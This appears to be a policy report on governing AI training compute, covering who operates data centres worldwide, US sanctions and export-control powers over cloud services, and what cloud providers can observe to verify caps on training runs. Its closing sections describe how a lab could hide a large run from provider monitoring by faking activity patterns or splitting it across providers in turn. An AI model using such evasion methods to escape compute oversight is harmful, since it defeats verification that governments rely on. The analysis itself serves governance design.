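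The researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They read the sources themselves, copied nothing from the tool's summaries, and searched by hand where Perplexity found nothing clear. This was a practical way to cover so many countries, but the question's wording probably favours projects with a national label or a famous partner over ordinary commercial data centres.

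A company counted as the operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, but not if it supplied only money or hardware. This definition is looser than ideal for judging who could stop a training run. For example, EcoDataCenter and CoreWeave could each count as the operator of the same site in Sweden.

Few projects publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity. The results differ greatly depending on whether one counts projects or money.

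| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, including inside China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies ran fewer than one in five projects, but those projects accounted for almost half of the investment. The share of investment is the better guide here because large clusters matter most for training. However, the researchers found no operator for projects that make up 36% of the investment. The American share is 48% if American companies run none of those projects, 84% if they run all of them, and 75% if the unidentified projects resemble the others. For AI projects, the corresponding figures are 56%, 81% and 75%.

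The true share could be below even the lower figure. Many projects in the dataset have no published investment value, so they presumably count towards the number of projects but not the total investment. This may explain why operators from "other" foreign countries have 12% of the projects and 0% of the investment. It is more likely that few of their roughly 90 projects had a published value than that the projects cost almost nothing. If American companies are more inclined to announce large sums, the method overstates their share.

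The study includes planned projects as well as existing ones, so a promised billion dollars counts the same as a billion already spent. Some of the planned projects will fail. The researchers found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious trouble for 12% of all projects, 18% of those in Japan and 25% of those in France.

Richardson and colleagues also state that foreign companies operated about 53% of the investment. They appear to have added the American 48% to the Chinese 5%. But most of that 5% is Chinese companies operating in China, where they are not foreign. Chinese companies abroad account for only 1%, so the foreign share is nearer 49%, nearly all of it American. China looks weak as an alternative operator on these numbers, although poor public information about Chinese data centres makes the numbers less reliable.

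American and Chinese operators also seldom work in the same countries. The researchers found both in only five: Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia. They found investment with American but no Chinese operators in 26 countries, and the reverse in eight. A lab that wanted to switch from an American operator to a Chinese one near home would usually find none.

The more promising alternatives are domestic. India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa had projects worth more than $10 billion with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, though some may have one that hasn't been announced. American chips are hard to avoid even there. In every AI project where the researchers could identify the AI chips, an American company had designed them.

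### How far American authority reaches worldwide

Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, that 54% of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. The American government has a territorial claim to that part. Adding the American-operated share of the rest gives:

54% + (46% × 48%) ≈ 76%

Including the 56% figure for AI projects brings the total to about 80%. The authors call this a rough first estimate. The title of Synergy's publication refers to hyperscale data centres, so the 54% may not be a good measure of the specialised clusters that train AI models.

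Those clusters are more concentrated in the United States. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters there as of May 2025. CNAS gives the American and Chinese share of frontier computing power together as 90%, which leaves about a tenth for everyone else. If American companies operate 56% of that tenth and nothing in China, the calculation becomes:

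75% + (10% × 56%) ≈ 81%

The two calculations give nearly the same total but divide it differently. In the first, using the AI figure, American operators abroad add 26 percentage points to the share Washington can claim on its own soil. In the second, they add about six. The numbers come from different sources and measure slightly different things, so both totals are rough. Still, the comparison suggests that American authority over AI computing comes mostly from data centres on American soil, and that the operators' foreign data centres add little to it.

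That small addition can be most of the computing power a national lab has nearby. The Carnegie Endowment also estimates that all the major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe together have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana, built for the American lab Anthropic. A European lab that outgrows what Europe offers may have to rent in the United States, where both the operator and the territory are American, so no separate host state could give the operator a conflicting order.

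### The Oxford census and its three levels

Researchers at Oxford and Aalto counted the "cloud regions" where public cloud companies, whose services any paying customer can use, offer AI chips. A cloud region is a group of connected data centres in one area. The researchers covered nine providers with about 70% of the global market and sorted the regions by the three levels set out in *人工智能计算主权*.

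ITPro reports that the researchers found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. The Decoder gives the breakdown by provider.

| Level | Regions with AI chips |
|---|---|
| Territory | 26 in the United States, 22 in China, 27 in the European Union, 57 elsewhere |
| Nationality of the provider | 87 American, 39 Chinese, 6 European |
| Chip vendor | Nvidia in most cases |

The first two rows together show that at most 26 of the 87 American-run regions can be in the United States. American companies therefore run at least 61 of the 106 regions outside the country, or about 58%. This is close to the 56% of AI investment in the study of 775 projects, although the two groups of researchers counted different things. European providers run only six regions worldwide, so at least 21 of the 27 regions in the European Union have an American or Chinese provider.

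The agreement between the two studies is limited evidence, because both tend to miss small local companies. The Oxford researchers chose three providers from the United States, three from China and three from Europe. They report that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have AI regions on their own territory run by their own companies. With that choice of providers, no other country could have qualified. South Korea, for example, would have scored zero however many data centres Naver, a South Korean technology company, had built there. The researchers acknowledge that local providers outside their census may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

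Counts like these can go out of date quickly. In an earlier version of the census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins counted the cloud regions of six American and Chinese providers in October 2023. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of the regions offered at least one of the Nvidia chips on their list. France had one region with these chips, India had three, and Japan and South Korea had four each. None of the three regions in the Emirates had AI chips, but two years later Oracle was offering thousands of them in Abu Dhabi.

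In a count of regions, one with a handful of chips also counts the same as one with a huge cluster. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, including three from hyperscalers, and none could or would say how many chips a region has, which the companies treat as highly confidential. The experts generally agreed, however, that American regions were likely to have more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. If so, a count of regions makes the rest of the world look better equipped than it is.

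A claim that a country "has training compute" doesn't show how much it has. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, worked with the Oxford team and has since automated the data collection. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* reports that, in the 2023 data, 13 member countries had public cloud computing suitable for training advanced AI systems. The OECD's current method grades each location by the best chip available there, and an Nvidia A100, released in 2020, is enough for the top grade. A location can therefore qualify without having anything like the thousands of chips needed to train a frontier model.

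The OECD's current list leaves out Oracle, which runs Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud, and CoreWeave, whose machines Mistral used to train its early models. The OECD plans to add both.

Neoclouds could alter the balance between American and local operators. Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, counts 13 of them serving the European Union. Eight, including Mistral's cloud service, have their headquarters there. The count doesn't reflect the companies' size, however, and two of the three that the foundation names as the world's largest, CoreWeave and Crusoe, are American. The third, Nebius, is Dutch.

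### Projects since 2024

The figures on 775 projects end just before governments began building much faster. CNAS recorded 41 new government-backed projects in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2024, and 80% of them concerned infrastructure such as data centres. A lab looking for computing power today may have options that did not exist when Richardson and colleagues finished their search.

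More of the new projects also appear to be domestic. Among the infrastructure and model projects that CNAS tracks, the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and the summer of 2026, and roughly half of the projects added since January had none. Still, about half of all projects involve an American company, since more than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner and four-fifths of those have an American one.

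A "partner" can be anyone from a cloud company to a maker of network equipment, so this does not show a decline in American operators. Adastra 2 has American partners, but a French public body runs the machine. A.X K1 is listed with no foreign partner, although it needed more than a thousand Nvidia chips. Under a restraint agreement, the two would need different treatment from what their labels suggest, because no American company could log in and stop work on Adastra 2, but one might be able to stop work on A.X K1.

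CNAS correctly concludes that a national data centre shifts dependence from one layer of American technology to another. The shift still matters for a restraint agreement, because a chip maker has much less power than an operator to interrupt a training run.

### From a data centre to a lab

These shares don't give the probability that a particular lab depends on an American operator. Suppose a country has ten data centres of equal capacity, nine of them American-run, and its one national lab trains only in the tenth. The country is 90% dependent by capacity, but its lab is not dependent at all. A country could also own every data centre on its territory and have a national lab that depends on machines rented in Texas.

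The surveys do not record who rents the machines, or whether those customers are training or serving models. Banks, hospitals, government offices and American AI companies all use data centres abroad, so a cluster in Japan may have no Japanese labs among its customers.

If a lab trains at large scale outside the United States and China and has said nothing about its computers, a reasonable starting assumption is that an American company probably operates them, because American companies run more than half of the AI capacity there on either method of counting. The assumption should be weaker in South Korea or India, where the search for 775 projects found large sites with no known American operator, and weaker still if the lab has published evidence of buying its own chips.

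For A.X K1, the CNAS index gives the type and number of chips, the days of training and the numerical precision of the calculations, but not the company whose engineers kept the chips running. If a lab named that company in its model report, readers would not have to assume who it was.

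## Which government can legally stop or limit a lab's cloud service

The US government can order an American company that operates a lab's computers to stop or limit service, but only if a law allows the order. As of early December 2026, no American rule requires a licence for the computing power that a French, Japanese or South Korean lab rents for its own work, but the government's emergency powers are broad enough to cut off such a lab. The government also has a new export rule for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, and it could write a similar one for other countries.

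### Handing over data, ending service and requiring a licence

European arguments about American clouds often begin with the CLOUD Act of 2018. This law lets American investigators with a warrant or similar order obtain data that an American provider controls, even if the provider stores it abroad. An order could cover a lab's weights or training data if they were relevant to a criminal investigation. It might expose the lab's secrets, but it wouldn't stop a training run. A government could therefore use the Act to gather evidence that a lab had broken a limit on training, but not to enforce the limit directly.

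The American government would most likely use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 to order a cloud company to stop serving a customer. After declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, the president can forbid Americans to do business with particular foreigners. In practice, the Treasury adds the customer to its sanctions list, and American companies must stop dealing with that customer immediately unless the Treasury gives them time to wind down. If the Treasury listed a French lab, CoreWeave would have to close the lab's account whether the chips were in Texas or in Sweden.

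This power may not reach a provider's foreign subsidiaries. Most sanctions programmes bind American companies and their foreign branches but not subsidiaries incorporated abroad, with Iran and Cuba as the main exceptions. A provider's French subsidiary might therefore argue that it can keep serving the lab. But the American parent could not legally help it, and few subsidiaries could run a large cluster for long without the parent's engineers and software.

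Export controls require a company to get a licence in advance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce. BIS can refuse a licence or grant it on conditions, such as a maximum number of chips, so licensing is better suited than sanctions to limiting a training run without ending it. But export law was written for goods, software and technology, and it is not obvious that a lab that rents computers receives any of these.

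### Is renting a computer an export?

For many years the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) thought that providing cloud computing was not an export. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that a company that provides computing capacity does not ship or transmit anything to the user. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes two similar opinions that followed. In 2011 BIS decided that cloud providers did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it decided that customers who use software in the cloud without downloading it do not receive an export.

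These opinions concerned particular cases, and none was an act of Congress. Cloud companies still organised their compliance around them for nearly twenty years, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) notes.

The question became urgent after BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them in Malaysia, or even in the United States. American officials and legislators have tried several ways to close this gap, some of which would also have affected labs in allied countries.

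In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify all their foreign customers, including any French lab, and report those whose training runs might produce a large model useful for cyberattacks. The department could then have restricted or closed the accounts of particular customers or countries over malicious cyber activity. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025, and there is no sign that the department finalized it.

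The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, would have rationed the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added a control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners, which included France, Japan and South Korea but not the Emirates. Certain companies could have obtained a single authorisation to build data centres around the world if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. That limit might have left an American provider unable to expand near a lab elsewhere.

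BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. In guidance issued the same month, it warned that a licence might be necessary if a customer from an arms-embargoed country would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. This approach depended on what the customer intended to do with a model, which is much harder to establish than the number of chips the customer rents.

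Congress has considered giving BIS explicit authority over cloud rentals. The House passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 and sent it to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). If the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

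The *Remote Access Security Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would add remote access to the activities that BIS can control. Its definition covers any "foreign person" who uses an item under American export jurisdiction over a network from another location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. Read literally, this includes a French engineer in Paris who logs in to Mistral's own Nvidia chips in Essonne, because advanced chips made with American technology stay under American export law wherever they are. The bill's sponsors have said that their concern is China, but the definition does not mention China, and the bill would give BIS much wider power than that concern requires. BIS would still have to write regulations specifying who needs a licence.

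A weaker bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse voluntarily, the news agency IANS reported in *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). The bill would not require anyone to stop providing service.

### How the November 2026 rule works

BIS did not wait for Congress. On 16 November 2026 it released an interim final rule, which takes effect first and invites comments afterwards. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). It requires a licence for chips in a foreign data centre when five things are true:

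1. The hardware is an advanced AI chip, or a server containing one, that falls under American export law. Putting the chip into a foreign-made server does not free it.
2. The data centre is outside the United States.
3. The data centre provides computing power "to or for" a company from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The headquarters of the company's ultimate parent also counts, so a Chinese firm cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.
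4. The computing power provided to such companies exceeds 12 million in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in American export rules. Data centres that pool their resources count as one.
5. The supplier knows this, or is aware of a high probability that it is true.

The fifth condition is harder to avoid than it appears. Nvidia, for example, must now ask a foreign data centre for the results of its know-your-customer checks, which identify the customers renting its machines and their ultimate owners. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that Nvidia knew about a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calls this a duty to know the customer's customers.

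The third condition also covers indirect customers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as including customers from unrestricted countries that train models for a restricted company, help to train them or provide models to it. This is the part of the rule that could affect a French lab. If a Chinese company hired the lab to train a model on more than 12 million TPP in Sweden, the operator would need an American licence even though the lab is French. It is unclear how the rule treats a lab that publishes its weights for anyone, including Chinese companies, to download.

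BIS decides on applications case by case. It exempts computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier reports the arrangement. A system that generates new text, images or software does not qualify for this exemption.

### What 12 million TPP means in chips

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it is processing. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

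1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A customer would need 758 H100s to exceed the threshold. National Law Review calculated such figures for several kinds of hardware, but BIS did not publish any.

| Nvidia hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 rack with 72 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
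| GB300 rack with 72 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This threshold is low compared with the computing power national labs use. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on at least 1,024 H200s, or 16 million TPP. Mistral's 4,000 Blackwell chips total at least 144 million TPP, twelve times the threshold. If BIS applied the same threshold to every foreign lab, both would need licences. The AI Diffusion Rule allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, enough for about 1,700 H100s.

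The threshold does not work like a cap on training compute, because TPP measures capacity at one moment and ignores how long the customer uses it. Suppose a Chinese company rents 333 B200s, one fewer than the threshold requires, and each sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, as in the earlier estimate for Mistral Large 4. Over a year, or 31.5 million seconds, it would perform:

333 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP

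A customer willing to wait could therefore carry out a run as large as a 10²⁵ cap would allow without needing a licence. A restraint agreement that used the American threshold would also have to limit how long a run can last.

### Existing customers and the 90-day period

A chip can become subject to the rule after a data centre has installed it. If an operator in Norway bought its chips for Norwegian customers and later rents 400 B200s to a Chinese company, it then needs a licence, even if another firm imported the chips. The obligation applies to anyone who possesses or is responsible for the hardware, with no exception for data centres run by American companies.

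Operators that were already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have 90 days to get a licence to continue. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts the 90 days from publication, so the deadline is 17 February 2027. A training run as long as Mistral's two-month run for Large 4 could finish before then.

The consequences for an operator that misses the deadline are uncertain. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift, or define the "significant" amount of computing power that makes one necessary. In *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), A&O Shearman considers it reasonable to assume that "significant" means more than 12 million TPP, and describes the penalty as future export restrictions. Such restrictions would hurt an operator that planned to expand but would not shut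 down its existing machines.

### A rule about chips, not about cloud services

BIS has applied its controls to cloud computing without declaring it an export. American export regulations treat a change in how someone uses a controlled item within a foreign country as a "transfer (in-country)", which can need a licence just as a shipment can. When the Norwegian operator starts serving the Chinese company, the chips keep the same location and owner, but their use changes, and BIS requires a licence for that change. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) reports that BIS calls this a logical extension of its existing controls.

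WilmerHale is less sure that BIS has the authority. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that under current law BIS "has no authority to require a license" for this kind of access. A company challenging the rule could cite both BIS's support for the bill and McCormick's statement. But a lawsuit would be difficult, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from the ordinary procedure for challenging government agencies in court.

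The rule depends on exports, so it does not cover computers inside the United States. Chips installed there have not been exported, and "transfer (in-country)" refers only to foreign countries. National Law Review notes that the rule's text does not cover a Chinese company that rents computing power from an American data centre. This gap is large because most of the world's advanced AI clusters are in the United States. The Remote Access Security Act would allow BIS to close it.

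BIS has also reinterpreted an older rule. Since October 2023 it has required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China or another restricted country. It now says this always covered chips for data centres where such a company remotely used more than half of the computing power. National Law Review mocks the idea that a ban could have existed for three years without the industry noticing. BIS has asked companies that broke the rule under this interpretation to report themselves.

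An allied lab has some protection, because the November rule's list of restricted countries is based on American arms embargoes and would have to be changed to include France. But the 2009 opinion protects the lab less than it used to, because BIS has shown that it will narrow the opinion without a new law and can make the change effective on the day of publication.

### Do the new chip licences push labs towards American clouds?

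The same rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS thinks there is too high a risk that chips sent there will end up in China. It will take into account how well each government enforces its own export controls and cooperates with American officials. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

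The supplier doesn't need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It only has to send BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists what the report must contain, including the companies involved, the product, its total processing performance (TPP) and the quantity.

Suppose a Malaysian lab needs 1,000 B200s in Kuala Lumpur. If it buys the chips, or if a Malaysian cloud company buys them on its behalf, the seller needs a licence. If Amazon installs the same chips in its own Malaysian data centre, the seller files a report. The lab can then rent them from Amazon without a licence, provided it isn't working for a restricted company. The rule therefore lets American operators acquire new chips more easily than local operators can.

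Labs will not necessarily move. Purchases are still allowed with a licence, and BIS might approve ordinary ones quickly. The Malaysian lab could also rent from a Japanese operator in Japan without either of them needing a licence for this work. Chips already in place can keep serving local customers. Labs that had always rented from American companies will see no difference. The rule is only a few weeks old, and there are no figures yet on how many licences BIS grants or how long it takes.

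The effect on new data centres is easier to predict than the effect on labs. If licences are slow, American companies will own a growing share of the new chips in these five countries, and the US government will have a legal claim over more of the computing power there. The monthly reports will also give BIS a fairly exact count of the chips American operators receive, which would help verify a restraint agreement, though only for American-run computers.

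The Emirates are subject to a separate licence requirement, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain approved companies, according to Holland & Knight. A&O Shearman says BIS presumes that it will approve the other applications. An Emirati lab is therefore likely to get its chips, but it depends on American officials continuing to approve them.

According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS is also pursuing consequences for countries that evade the rule, including import restrictions and a lower status in the export-control system. A host state that told its data centres to ignore BIS would risk the whole country's chip supply.

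### What the June 2026 order shows

The November rule exempts allies, but the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic five months earlier did not. In response, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide, including Claude Fable 5. Reports that the order also affected OpenAI's models are unconfirmed.

If the department relied on export law, it interpreted that law more broadly than BIS had before. Export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which could explain why the order referred to foreign nationals instead of foreign countries. But people who use Fable 5 do not download it, and the 2014 opinion held that using software in the cloud is not an export when nothing is downloaded. The order suggests that an advisory opinion gives foreign customers little protection once the government decides there is an emergency.

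The US government was willing to cut off allies at short notice, but an order to a cloud provider would probably affect fewer customers. A cloud company knows who its largest customers are, so it would have no reason to disconnect all of them to comply with an order about one French lab.

### A French lab on American-run computers in the United States

The US government has its strongest legal position when a French lab trains in Texas, because the computers, the building and the operator are all under American jurisdiction. The November rule does not cover the lab, but the president could use emergency powers against it, and the Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require a licence.

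France could do little to keep the run going. The European Union's 1996 blocking statute forbids companies in the EU to comply with certain American sanctions, and the European Commission can add more American laws to the statute's list. But the statute does not bind a company incorporated in Delaware. A 1968 French law restricts giving commercial and technical documents to foreign authorities as evidence, but it does not cover the loss of access to computers.

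The EU could retaliate against the provider's European business. Its anti-coercion regulation, in force since the end of 2023, allows it to restrict trade, services and access to public contracts when another country uses economic pressure to change European policy. The Commission must first investigate, and the member states must agree that coercion occurred. This takes months, so retaliation might deter an order or help get it lifted, but it would come too late to save a two-month training run.

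### The same lab on American-run computers in France

If the American company's computers are in France, the US government can still sanction the lab and order the parent company to stop serving it. The French government also has powers over the site.

A French court could order the provider's local subsidiary to honour its contract and fine it for each day it refuses. The blocking statute would also bind that subsidiary if the Commission had added the relevant American law to the statute's list. The EU's Court of Justice set a precedent in 2021 in a case about phone and internet service. Telekom Deutschland, a German company whose parent has large American interests, had cancelled Bank Melli Iran's contracts after the United States reimposed sanctions. The court ruled that companies must obey the blocking statute even if no American official has contacted them. If the evidence suggests that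 a company cancelled a contract to comply with American sanctions, the company must prove that it had another reason.

The same judgment also limits this protection. The judges held that a court must weigh the harm to the customer against the company's losses from disobeying the US government. A cloud company that earns most of its money in the United States could argue that those losses would be ruinous.

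France could go further and requisition the data centre. French defence law allows this when there is a threat to activities essential to the life of the nation, although an ordinary commercial training run would be hard to present in those terms. Even if the requisition succeeded, France might get the chips without the passwords and software needed to run them.

France is in a better position to stop the run because it can act against the lab, the site or the operator's local staff, but it would need a suitable law. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission restrict the sale of a general-purpose model or have it withdrawn from the European market, but does not require labs to get a licence to train one. France would probably have to legislate before it could promise under a restraint agreement that its labs would not exceed a cap.

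Either government could therefore halt this run unless the provider was willing to defy it.

### The lab on its own chips in France

Mistral's cluster at Bruyères-le-Châtel is close to this third case, and no American company can disconnect it. Sanctions would bar Nvidia from supplying new chips, repairs and support, and would stop Microsoft's payments for capacity. Mistral could still finish a run it had already started. France is the host state and the home state of both the lab and the operator, so a French order would face no competing order from another host state or operator's home state.

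American law applies even to chips that Mistral, a French company, owns and uses in France. Because Mistral rents computing power to outside customers, it counts as a foreign data centre under the November rule. It would need a licence from the US government to provide more than 223 B300s' worth of capacity to a company with a Chinese parent. When Microsoft becomes its tenant, Mistral may also have to ask who Microsoft's customers are.

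If Mistral ignored the rule, BIS could put it on the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American-controlled goods. Listing would block its next purchase of chips. It might not stop Mistral from renting computers, because the list restricts goods, software and technology, and on BIS's older view a rented computer is none of these. Sanctions would more reliably prevent an American provider from taking the lab back as a customer.

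France could forbid Mistral to cooperate with American inspectors, and the 1968 law might already prevent it from handing over some of its records. This would protect Mistral's customers from disclosure, but Mistral could lose its supply of chips. The rule treats a data centre that is "unable to provide" information about its customers the same as one that refuses, so a French ban on disclosure would give Nvidia a reason not to deliver.

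## What a cloud provider can see, refuse and influence

A government that orders a cloud company to limit a lab's training depends on the company's engineers to carry out the order. They have to find the lab's computers among those of many other customers, work out whether a large training run is under way, and cut it back or end it. Heim and colleagues proposed four roles for cloud providers in regulating AI: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by restricting access. Providers already secure their data centres and keep records for business reasons. Verifying and enforcing on a government's behalf would mostly be new to them.

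### What a provider knows without reading customer data

A cloud company needs a lot of information just to bill customers correctly and keep its machines running. Heim and colleagues compared the privacy policies of large and small providers and interviewed six providers to find out what they collect.

| Information | What it tells the provider | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses, payment details, login locations | Who the customer is | Yes, much of it |
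| Number and type of chips, hours rented | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use, traffic between servers | Whether the chips are busy, and roughly with what | Yes, but the work becomes slower or dearer |
| Activity inside each chip, where the provider collects it | A closer estimate of the computing done | Yes, at a similar cost |
| Code, training data, settings | What the customer is building | Providers don't normally look |

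A provider's most reliable information about a customer is how many chips it rents, because a customer who wants 8,000 chips has to ask for them. Identity is easier to fake. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommends know-your-customer checks modelled on those of banks. Very few customers rent enough chips for frontier training, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly. A well-known lab such as Mistral has no reason to hide its name, but the checks are harder when an unknown firm rents a cluster on a lab's behalf.

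Providers secure the building, the hardware and the network, while the customer manages its own passwords, staff and software. Heim and colleagues judge that this arrangement protects a careful lab against opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not against state-backed hackers. A country that has promised not to train a model under a restraint agreement could therefore still steal one.

How much a provider can see of what a customer is running depends on the type of rental. On most cloud servers, the provider runs a layer of software beneath the customer's own. With a "bare metal" rental, the customer runs all the software on the machine, so the provider knows less about what each chip is doing. The provider still controls the network and can disconnect the cluster.

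### Recognising a training run

A provider can recognise training from the outside by its pattern of activity. Thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate for weeks, exchange data with one another in regular cycles, and have little contact with the internet. A cluster that serves users, by contrast, receives a stream of requests over the internet.

Researchers have trained software to recognise such patterns. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, the software distinguished between ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using technical measurements from more than 3,000 computing jobs. Other researchers had some success using only data on power use.

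These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a commercial data centre, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups and with standardised software. A 5% error rate is also high when the target is rare. If a provider checked 1,000 jobs, of which five were frontier training runs, it would raise about 50 false alarms. Checking only customers with very large clusters would avoid most of these. Heim and colleagues suggest that these customers should also declare what they are running, so that the provider can check the declaration against its measurements and ask about any mismatch.

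A lab could try to hide a training run by changing its software to leave chips partly idle or generate fake internet traffic, so that the cloud provider saw a different pattern of use. This would waste expensive computing time, but a lab might accept that if it otherwise couldn't train at all.

The provider can't tell from these measurements what a model is for. A lab could use the same cluster for the same 60 days to train a model for French lawyers or one for breaking into computer networks, and its bill would be the same. The provider also can't tell how capable the model will be. More computing generally makes a model more capable, but better algorithms and data can too.

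Some newer chips, including Nvidia's H100, have a protected area that could let a customer prove selected facts about its work without revealing the rest. For example, a lab might prove that it had run a required safety test without showing anyone its code. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use.

### Estimating a run from the bill

The earlier formula for training compute needs the number of useful operations per chip. A provider can estimate this by multiplying the chip's peak speed by its utilisation, the share of that speed that the customer actually achieves:

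total operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a lab rents 8,000 H100s for 60 days. Each has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 60 days is about 5.18 million seconds. If utilisation is 40%, the estimate is:

8,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.18 million ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

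The provider knows from its own bill how many chips the lab used and for how many days, and it knows the chips' peak speed from the manufacturer. Only utilisation is uncertain. At 30% utilisation the run would use 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and at 50% it would use 2.1 × 10²⁵. This uncertainty hardly matters for a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, since the lab would exceed it at any utilisation above 24%.

Two other assumptions can change the result more. A lab that trains with 8-bit numbers can get about twice as many operations per second from the same chips. The lab might also have used the cluster for ten small runs instead of one large one, in which case none broke the cap. The provider can work out an upper limit on the size of any single run from the bill, but it needs the technical measurements to find out how the customer divided the time.

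Published estimates of this kind need checking. Heim and colleagues calculate that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. But with the peak speed used above, the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations for that many chips, so about 38,000 would be enough. If an agreement used the higher figure to convert its cap into a number of chips, it would allow runs more than 50% larger than intended.

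### Splitting the run between two providers

The same lab could hide the size of its run by dividing it between two companies. It could rent half the chips from each at the same time, or rent the full number from one company for a month and then from the other.

| Arrangement | Chips each provider sees | Days | Operations each provider can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 8,000 | 60 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
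| Two providers at the same time | 4,000 | 60 | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Two providers in turn | 8,000 | 30 | 8.3 × 10²⁴ |

Under a cap of 10²⁵, either way of splitting the run would look legal to both providers.

Using two providers' clusters at once is technically difficult, because large-scale training needs fast links between all the chips. Each provider would also notice the traffic between the clusters, since providers measure and sometimes charge for data entering or leaving a cluster.

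Using two cloud providers in turn is much easier than using both at once. Labs regularly save their progress during training in case a machine fails. A lab can copy the saved parameters and settings to the second provider and continue training there, with only one large transfer.

Heim and colleagues therefore recommend that providers record the rate of computing as well as the total. In the example, 8,000 chips perform 3.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second and would pass 10²⁵ operations in about 36 days. The provider could ask questions as soon as the lab rented a cluster of that size. But if the lab left after 30 days, the provider would have no proof that the run had continued elsewhere.

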